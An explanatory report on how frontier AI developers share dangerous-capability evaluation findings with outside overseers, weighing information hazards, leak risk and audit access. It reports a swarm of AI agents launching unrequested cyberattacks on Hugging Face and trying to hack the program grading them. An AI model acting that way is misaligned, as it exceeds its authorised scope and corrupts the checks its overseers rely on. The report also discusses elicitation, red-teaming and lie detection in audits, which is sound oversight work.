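# Sharing Dangerous-Capability Findings with Outside Overseers: Security, Secrecy and Legal Limits

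## Who the outside overseers are and what there is to show them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. They test their models for the ability to help with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The result of such a test is a dangerous-capability finding. Developers also hold other material that could do damage in the wrong hands: unreleased models, details of how their safeguards work, and security flaws that the models have found in other people's software.

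Several kinds of outside overseers have the job of checking developers, and they can't check much if they see only public information. But each additional person who sees confidential material might leak it or have it stolen. The law forbids some disclosures, requires a few, and leaves many to the developer's judgment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts deep, secure access to non-public information so that they can verify a developer's claims about safety and security and publish conclusions others can rely on. The paper argues that public disclosure alone is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It also argues against relying on the company's word, because firms in other industries have a patchy record of checking themselves. It points out that companies already show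 secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (hackers whom a firm hires to find its weaknesses). Several of the contributors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the comparison with other industries doesn't depend on who makes it.

### The overseers

An outside overseer is anyone who has a role in checking a developer but is not its employee or executive. Overseers' obligations to the company vary considerably. The strongest is a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put another party's interests ahead of one's own. The table shows the usual obligations, but a particular contract or statute can change them.

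| Overseer | Role | Duty to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Sits and votes on the board but has no job at the company, like the members of OpenAI's safety committee | Yes: fiduciary duties of care and loyalty |
| Trustee | Holds power over the company through a separate trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors | Not as a trustee: the main duty is to the trust's purpose or beneficiaries |
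| Board observer | Attends board meetings without a vote | Usually only what the observer's agreement says |
| Unpaid adviser | Gives an opinion when the company asks | Usually none beyond a signed promise of confidentiality |
| Contracted evaluator | Tests models or examines safety practices under a contract | Contractual duties only |
| Statutory auditor | Carries out an audit that a law requires | Contractual and professional duties, alongside a duty to stay independent |
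| Government tester | Tests models for the state, like the staff of CAISI, a US Commerce Department centre renamed CAISSI in 2026 | None of loyalty; the duty is to the state, though secrecy rules may protect the company |

A director who passes a finding to a friend breaches a duty that a court can enforce, while an adviser who did the same but had signed nothing may not have broken any contract. But loyalty to the company can also make a director slow to warn people outside it, and a government tester has no such loyalty.

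Some overseers do not fit the table well. Embedded evaluators are contracted evaluators who work inside the developer's offices and systems with access close to that of an employee. They can drift from checking the developer's work to helping with it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of four outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026. OpenAI describes the main aim of Goodfire's assessment as monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, and its main audience as OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will also publish findings, so it does provide some outside oversight, but its role differs from that of a firm that reports to the board or the public.

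### What a capability evaluation produces

Testers start from a route to harm, such as an intruder taking over a company's network, and break it into tasks that a model can attempt in a safe setting. They then try to draw out the model's best possible performance, a step called elicitation. They may use a version of the model that does not refuse, give it software tools, rewrite the instructions, train it further on similar tasks and let it try many times. Software records every step of every attempt in a transcript. Graders mark the attempts, and the score is the share that succeed. The testers compare this score with human performance and with a threshold that the developer set in advance. In a separate round, they switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them. The developer then judges how dangerous the model is and what protection it needs.

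The elicitation method can change the score greatly. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in task in 5 percent of attempts. If the testers allow 20 independent attempts and count the task as solved when any one of them works, the chance of a solution is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A reader who sees only one of these figures, without the method, could be badly misled.

An evaluation and the work around it thus leave a developer with material of very different sensitivity. From least to most dangerous in a thief's hands, with an invented example of each:

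1. A headline conclusion: the model stays below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons.
2. A score: the model completed 14 of the 20 steps in a simulated attack on a network.
3. Full transcripts: the complete record of that attack, including the commands that worked.
4. The elicitation method: the instructions, tools and extra training that took the model from failure to success, which someone else could apply to a similar model.
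5. Details of the safeguards: the rules by which a filter recognises a dangerous chemistry question, and therefore how to word a question that slips past.
6. An unpatched flaw: a weakness that the model found in a widely used program and that the program's maker has not yet repaired.
7. The model weights: the numbers a model learns in training, with which anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

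The order depends on how much harm a leak could do and how hard it would be to undo. A developer can rebuild a filter after its rules leak. An unpatched flaw exposes everyone who runs the program until a repair reaches them, and most of those people have never heard of the evaluation. Once model weights have been copied, no one can recall them.

This order is only rough. A transcript from a cyber test may contain an unpatched flaw, and then it needs the same protection as the flaw. Even a headline, if it confirms that something is possible when others had doubted it, can be an information hazard, which is a risk created when true information spreads to people who could do harm with it. The form of access matters as much as the item. An evaluator who sends questions to an unreleased model on the developer's own machines uses the weights without holding a copy, which is much less risky than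 keeping one on the evaluator's laptop.

Material can be highly sensitive commercially without being dangerous. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish some material relevant to its safety work because it could be useful to malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. A schedule of how much computing power a company will devote to its next model would be very useful to a competitor but would not help a would-be poisoner. A confidentiality agreement and a rule on conflicts of interest may be enough to protect commercial information from competitors, but material that could help an attacker also needs protection from theft, however trustworthy the recipient.

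Evaluators want both kinds of material. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, computing power allocation, governance records and staff interviews, with access in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. OpenAI's terms for its four assessors, which Mowshowitz quotes, mention checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers. Brundage and colleagues would give the evaluators' full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

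### May, must and should

When a developer declines to show an overseer something, the reason it offers is often that it "can't". The word covers three separate matters.

Whether the developer *may* show the material to an overseer depends on what the law and the developer's contracts forbid. US export rules, for instance, treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and a person without a security clearance may not see classified results. The developer *must* show the material if a statute, a contract or the company's own constitution gives the overseer a right to it. It *should* do so if the benefit to the overseer's judgment outweighs the added risk of a leak.

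The answers come apart in practice:

- The best available expert on a pathogen is a foreign national, and the test results include controlled technology. Showing them might be wise, but without a licence it could be illegal.
- An unpaid adviser asks to read the transcripts of a cyber test. No law stands in the way and nothing obliges the company to agree, so prudence decides the matter alone.
- An independent director asks for the elicitation method before voting on a release. The security team thinks that nobody outside the testing group should have it. The director may nonetheless have a legal claim to see it, and then the company has to find a safe way of showing what it would rather not show.

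Anthropic writes that it "can't publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work" because of the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity. These reasons are not legal prohibitions, and they concern sharing with the public, so they leave open what a vetted evaluator might see. The company offers evaluators deep access as a substitute for publication. When a developer says it "can't" share something, it helps to ask whether the obstacle is the law or a worry about leaks, because a licence or clearance can remove a legal bar, while a worry about leaks calls for a secure room or fewer readers.

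Most outside evaluators have had little except the contracts they could negotiate to oblige developers to show them anything. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

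In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers offered outsiders far more access than such contracts had usually given. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his offer in an essay, as *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

Two developments prompted *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had, according to the essay, been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei conceded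 that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition might be able to take over the entire internet.

Under the pledge, a team of embedded evaluators gets "ongoing, employee-like access". Its job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Unlike the evaluators, who are there by invitation, bank supervisors have the state's power to demand documents.

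"Employee-like" is also a loose standard, since a company that guards its secrets well does not show every employee everything. Within a week, evaluators tried to define it more precisely. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum asked for the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as an internal assessor has, along with unhampered contact with the board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation.

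The US government's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The title reflects an executive order of the same day, the subject of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

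- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

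The outside evaluator and the independent director, two of the overseers in the table, therefore have a place in the accord. An evaluator can hardly judge controls on biological risk without learning something about what the model can do in biology, so the third and fourth layers both involve dangerous-capability findings. As Mascellino describes them, however, the layers specify tasks and lines of reporting but not what an auditor or a director may see.

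The accord creates no legal obligation either. It adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, though its text states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord deliberately light-touch and reports that its signatories and sponsors already read it differently: Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing self-regulation through a joint standards body even before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

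The two companies then began to carry out their promises. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It gives each assessor access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs, and the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and thinks the arrangement plausibly meets the White House Accord, but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September. His criticism is fair on the wording, because access to some resources for each evaluation is narrower than an employee's general access, though it may be easier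 to defend on security grounds.

Amodei has since called for a law on frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for it, including embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. Such a law could give evaluators a right of access, where they now depend on an invitation that the developer is free to narrow.

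## When knowing a finding is itself dangerous

Developers that limit what overseers may see often say the material could help an attacker. The usual term for this worry, information hazard, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The definition in his *Information Hazards* (2011) covers the potential spread of harmful information as well as its actual spread, so a result locked in a developer's files is already a hazard. Bostrom catalogues the ways knowledge can do harm but does not weigh them against its benefits, so calling a finding an information hazard doesn't settle who should see it.

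Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to test results. A data hazard is a specific piece of data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person can act on without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent option, even one already public, and so saves an attacker from searching through a vast number of options.

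One test can produce all three. Suppose, to invent a case, that a model manages to take over the controls of a common type of water pump. A tester could tell a director about it in three ways:

- "The model can take over these pumps." This is an idea hazard. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb: once someone has shown that a thing is possible, others are more likely to set out to copy it and succeed.
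- "It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts." The score adds an attention hazard. Next to the scores for other targets, it shows an attacker which target is softest.
- "This is how it did it." The transcript is a data hazard, and an attacker can follow it without having the model at all.

Even a sign that somebody takes a weapon seriously can lead others to pursue it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. It also reports that, before the Second World War, the public renunciation of biological weapons at Geneva suggested to Japan that Western powers thought them useful. A developer can sometimes announce a finding and withhold the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 when they said that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography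 but named no algorithms.

Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. If a company publicly refuses to show its directors the results of one test, outsiders can guess roughly what they were.

### The argument for telling nobody else

The case for withholding a finding even from a handful of trusted overseers has four premises:

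1. The finding would give real help to someone who wants to do serious harm.
2. Nobody can undo a leak.
3. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely.
4. The overseers would not improve the developer's decisions enough to make up for the added risk.

If all four hold, the developer should keep the finding to the staff who need it, even if every overseer acts in good faith. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an essay on dangerous research, points out that a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard permanently. On this view, a conscientious director who repeats a test result to raise the alarm can do as much damage as a spy. The essay leaves out references to dangerous work that is already public, since each repetition makes the details easier to find.

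The premises are much stronger for some findings than for others, and the evidence on each is uneven.

### How much the findings would help an attacker

Several groups have measured how much AI helps people with the kinds of biology a weapon-maker would need. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

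The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A very large effect from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

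Models of the same generation helped far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on weapons-relevant biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up only by doing the work. Another is that the models gave bad advice in the laboratory trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as ordering the right pieces, but many of them had also ordered several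 others, and only 29 used the right pieces with the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, so the bench work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Both pieces come from SecureBio, now one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the first was produced jointly with the research institute RAND. But the recount is based on notebooks and is more persuasive than the general argument.

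Much of the public evidence about the models of 2026 comes from developers' own documents. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in April, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the plans for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with the model's help had 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with an earlier model, and nobody produced a complete plan.

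Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of catastrophic potential, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's September *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusion on CB-2 and, as a precaution, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time.

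Some users have the training to exploit such help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that help from models had a fivefold effect. That is well above the trial's upper estimate of 2.62, but that estimate describes models more than a year old, so it is weak grounds for treating a finding about a current model as harmless.

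These figures measure the help a model gives, but an overseer reads findings about the model. A headline finding or a score gives an attacker very little unless the attacker can also use the model without its safeguards. If the developer has already published the headline finding, as Anthropic has by treating its models as CB-1, telling a director adds no hazard. A transcript is more dangerous because it contains the help itself. It could even be more useful to a novice than the model would be. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, and the people who produce a developer's transcripts are skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities. The premise that a leak would help an attacker is therefore weak for conclusions and scores, but strong for successful transcripts and the methods behind them.

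### What one more reader adds

Leaked words or files can't be taken back, but the harm they do can change. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more dangerous when the technique it depends on gets cheaper, or less dangerous with time. The harm also depends on who the likely attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers have probably found an easy idea already, but it is still worth guarding if the worry is a large number of unskilled ones, because many of them would never have found it alone.

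Some arithmetic helps with the claim that each reader adds risk. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 200 employees can read a finding and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18.1 percent.

Now add five overseers, each with a 1 percent chance of leaking, perhaps because they keep their notes on less secure machines. The chance becomes

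1 − (0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.99⁵) = 22.1 percent.

The five overseers add four percentage points to the risk of a leak, a lot for so few people, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If they worked under the same protections as the staff and leaked at the same rate, the total risk would be 18.5 percent. Nobody's rate is zero, since even people with high security clearances have leaked secrets. The developer could also admit the five overseers at 1 percent each and remove access for 50 employees who don't need it, which would bring the total back to 18.2 percent, so a company that gives a finding to 200 people but refuses it to five directors is not putting leak prevention first.

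The argument for withholding a finding is much stronger when few people already know it. If only ten employees know, the yearly chance of a leak is 1.0 percent, and telling the same five overseers raises it to 5.8 percent.

The sum also assumes that leaks are independent, but a single intruder in a shared system could take everyone's copy at once. For the same individual rates, clustered leaks make a year with at least one leak less likely than the formula gives. The sum also ignores where overseers read the finding. Overseers who read it on the developer's own machines give an intruder no new system to attack, while a report in a director's personal email does.

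The formula also leaves out severity, so a director who lets slip the headline finding counts as one leak, the same as an evaluator who loses the full transcript.

The largest omission is the value of the mistakes that overseers catch. Suppose the developer might make a serious mistake, such as releasing a model with too little protection, that would do as much harm as the leak. Since the overseers add about four percentage points to the risk of a leak, they are worth including if they prevent such a mistake in more than one year out of 25. If the leak would do ten times as much harm as the mistake, they would have to prevent one in about four years out of ten, which is a lot to expect of five part-time readers. This is a reason to show overseers a score that is relevant to a release decision, and to withhold a method that is relevant to very little they have to decide.

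### The bird flu papers

In 2011, a group of outsiders read a dangerous finding in full, and their advice changed as they learned more. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. The virologists Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads among people. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

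Fouchier, one of the scientists, first made the headline result public at a conference in September. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, to review both drafts. The board had no legal power to stop or change the articles, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that in December the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish only after removing the key information needed to repeat the experiments. It thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. Certain authorised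 researchers would still get the full details under the plan, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

The plan lasted only a few months. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government gave the board revised manuscripts with more information about how the altered viruses spread, and the board now recommended publishing them in full. This was only partly a reversal, because the board had voted on different drafts in December.

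*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the change. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and redaction had proved unworkable. According to Ken Berns, a board member, there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

The dispute was about publishing to the whole world, a far bigger step than letting a board read a draft. The board's access is evidence against the premise that overseers add too little, because its members could revise a first impression when they received more evidence. A panel that had heard only Fouchier's remark could not have done so. The practical obstacle Berns described is also much smaller for a developer, which has to choose a handful of readers and sign contracts with them, whereas the US government would have had to run a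 scheme for flu researchers in many countries.

The case also offers some support for secrecy. Lewis and colleagues observe that a loud public argument over whether to release something draws attention to it, so trying to impose secrecy late can do more harm than good. They recommend deciding how to handle dangerous results before the work begins. A developer could follow this advice by agreeing with its overseers before a test on who will see which results.

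### Who checks a claim of danger

A developer can easily claim that a finding is too dangerous to show, but checking the claim takes either the finding itself or a great deal of money. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026). A director who doubts a developer's account therefore can't have the trial repeated before voting on a release.

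The company's judgment may also be mistaken or self-serving. A company can use secrecy to hide embarrassing results as easily as dangerous ones, and an executive who wants to release a model has a reason to understate what it can do.

Lewis and colleagues recount a 2013 episode that shows how secrecy can make an honest mistake harder to correct. Scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because there was no treatment, they kept its genetic sequence out of the public database, and the journal agreed. This also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original reports on both how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. Correcting the error required only limited sharing, not public release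 of the sequence.

Judgments about AI models are open to similar doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not reach the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. If a threshold has no number, even a reader with every score can't tell whether the company applied it consistently. In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and arrange independent risk assessments.

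None of this means that claims of danger are usually false. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is normally a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the size of the hazard is very valuable, which is an argument for having somebody outside the company assess it.

If every claim of danger entitled all the overseers to see the finding, no finding could stay secret. A developer can avoid this by letting someone else judge the danger first. Hong and colleagues did this before they published their trial. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication, though two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. When a developer wants to keep a finding from its overseers, one independent specialist could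 read the material and tell the overseers only whether the reason for withholding it is sound. At the invented rates above, adding this reader would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 18.1 to 19.0 percent.

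## How much an overseer must see to judge a risk

The case for secrecy assumes that overseers would improve a developer's decisions too little to justify the added risk of a leak. Whether that is true depends largely on what the developer shows them, since a director who hears only a conclusion can hardly correct it. The argument for access goes as follows:

1. An overseer has to judge whether the developer's claim about a risk is justified.
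2. That takes evidence as well as the conclusion.
3. The evidence overlaps with hazardous or secret detail.
4. So the developer must share some of that detail with the overseer.

The first premise is true of only some overseers. A trustee who checks that the company ran the tests it promised needs little more than a dated record of them, while a director who votes on a release has to judge the risk itself.

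In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote that none of them believed the model met its threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the unpublished questionnaire, whose key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an answer from an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have counted as evidence of safety. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic went back to them. One of the five never answered the question directly, and the company's summary treated this as a no.

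METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. The evidence Anthropic had presented was too weak to support that conclusion.

The same review counts against the third premise. The questionnaire was confidential, but an attacker could not have used it. Much of what an overseer needs to know about a weapons test is just as harmless, such as the number of tasks, the number of attempts and how well human experts did. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer's public report on a chemical or biological test should contain, and most of the items are similarly harmless. If an item would be hazardous to publish, they recommend that the developer leave it out, show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. So a developer can fairly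 reply that results stripped of harmful content are often sufficient.

### One release decision at three levels of access

Suppose a developer asks a director to approve a model's release. The company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of virology tasks.

The director receives only the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. The director can ask questions and compare the answers with what the company said about its last model, but has no way to find a mistake in the test.

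(b) The director receives scores and methods without harmful content. The model solved 3 of 10 tasks, with one attempt at each and its safety training in place. Human experts solved 4 of 10. A careful reader can now find three problems:

- There were too few trials. A model that really solves half of such tasks would still solve three or fewer out of ten about 17 percent of the time. With 100 tasks, it would solve 30 or fewer only about once in 25,000 tests.
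- The threshold is too high. A model could do better than the experts and still not trigger the safeguards.
- The prompting was probably weak. One attempt per task, by a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, is likely to understate its ability, though the reader can't tell by how much.

(c) An evaluator working for the director receives the full transcripts and access to the model. In four of the seven failures the model refused to try, so it solved three of the six tasks it attempted, exactly the threshold. The evaluator then gives better instructions to a version that does not refuse, and it solves seven of the ten tasks.

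| Error | (a) Conclusion | (b) Scores and methods | (c) Transcripts and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Threshold set too high | Hidden | Visible if there is a human comparison | Visible |
| Refusals counted as inability | Hidden | Suspected at most | Visible |
| Weak prompting | Hidden | Partly visible | Measurable by running the test again |
| Faulty software or grading | Hidden | Usually hidden | Visible |
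| Invented or selected results | Hidden | Usually hidden | Often detectable |

Real reports contain errors that a reader at level (b) can catch. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report gave its models o3 and o1 the same score, 59 percent, on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. They needed no hazardous text for any of this. But none of the three reports fully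 described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have overturned the conclusion, so developers were publishing less than even level (b) requires.

Overseers can detect some errors only with level (c) access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that full transcripts can show whether a poor score reflects a real limit or inadequate testing. Because transcripts can be hazardous, a developer can share the failed attempts first. An overseer who suspects that a score is too low needs these most, and they usually contain less information useful to an attacker than successful attempts do. But an attempt marked as failed can still be hazardous if the grader wrongly rejected a sound plan.

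### What research says about limited access

Transcripts record only what a model did. Researchers have also asked how far inside the model an auditor needs to look. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors send inputs to a model and read its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
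- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights, and lets auditors train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the model's surroundings, such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a black-box audit can find failures but can't rule them out. Auditors who can train the model further may bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed, sometimes with just a few examples. The paper surveys other people's experiments, and some of its contributors worked for the evaluator Apollo Research, but the point about suppressed abilities applies directly to tests of weapons-related abilities. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. The two positions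 are compatible, because an audit can be informative without being rigorous.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the level of access should depend on the stakes. They think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and suggest white-box access when a model's capabilities have increased sharply or when the release decision depends on the results.

Unlike these papers, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) measured how much each kind of access helps an auditor. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deep each auditor's access to a model went, how many queries or example replies it had, and how large the auditor was. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks. For the second and third tasks, the score below is the chance that the auditor ranks a dishonest answer as more suspicious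 than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

- Fairness: the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. Looking deeper inside reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor was reasonably large.
- Manipulation: the auditor had to notice when a developer passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, using 1,500 small models. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, however many queries it made. With a view of all the internal layers, the average rose to about 0.69.
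- Lies: the auditor had to recognise false replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 example replies but no view inside, it scored 0.90. With only 100 examples and one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and one layer, 0.98.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and deeper access made the detectors worse on some kinds of lies.

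None of the tasks measures a dangerous capability, and the models in the first two are tiny, so the numbers don't apply to a test of how much a model helps with weapons. The difference between the tasks is still useful. An auditor who trusts the answers and wants a more precise estimate gains most from asking more questions. One who suspects that the developer has altered the answers needs something to check them against, which a director with only a sheet of scores lacks. Even deep access may not be enough to rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues reserve that for their highest level of assurance, which they consider not yet feasible.

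Auditors often get far less access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### Sending one expert or repeating the test

Even if some errors show up only in transcripts, one specialist qualified to check a claim of danger can read them on behalf of a whole board. METR has done similar work for the public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR then stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

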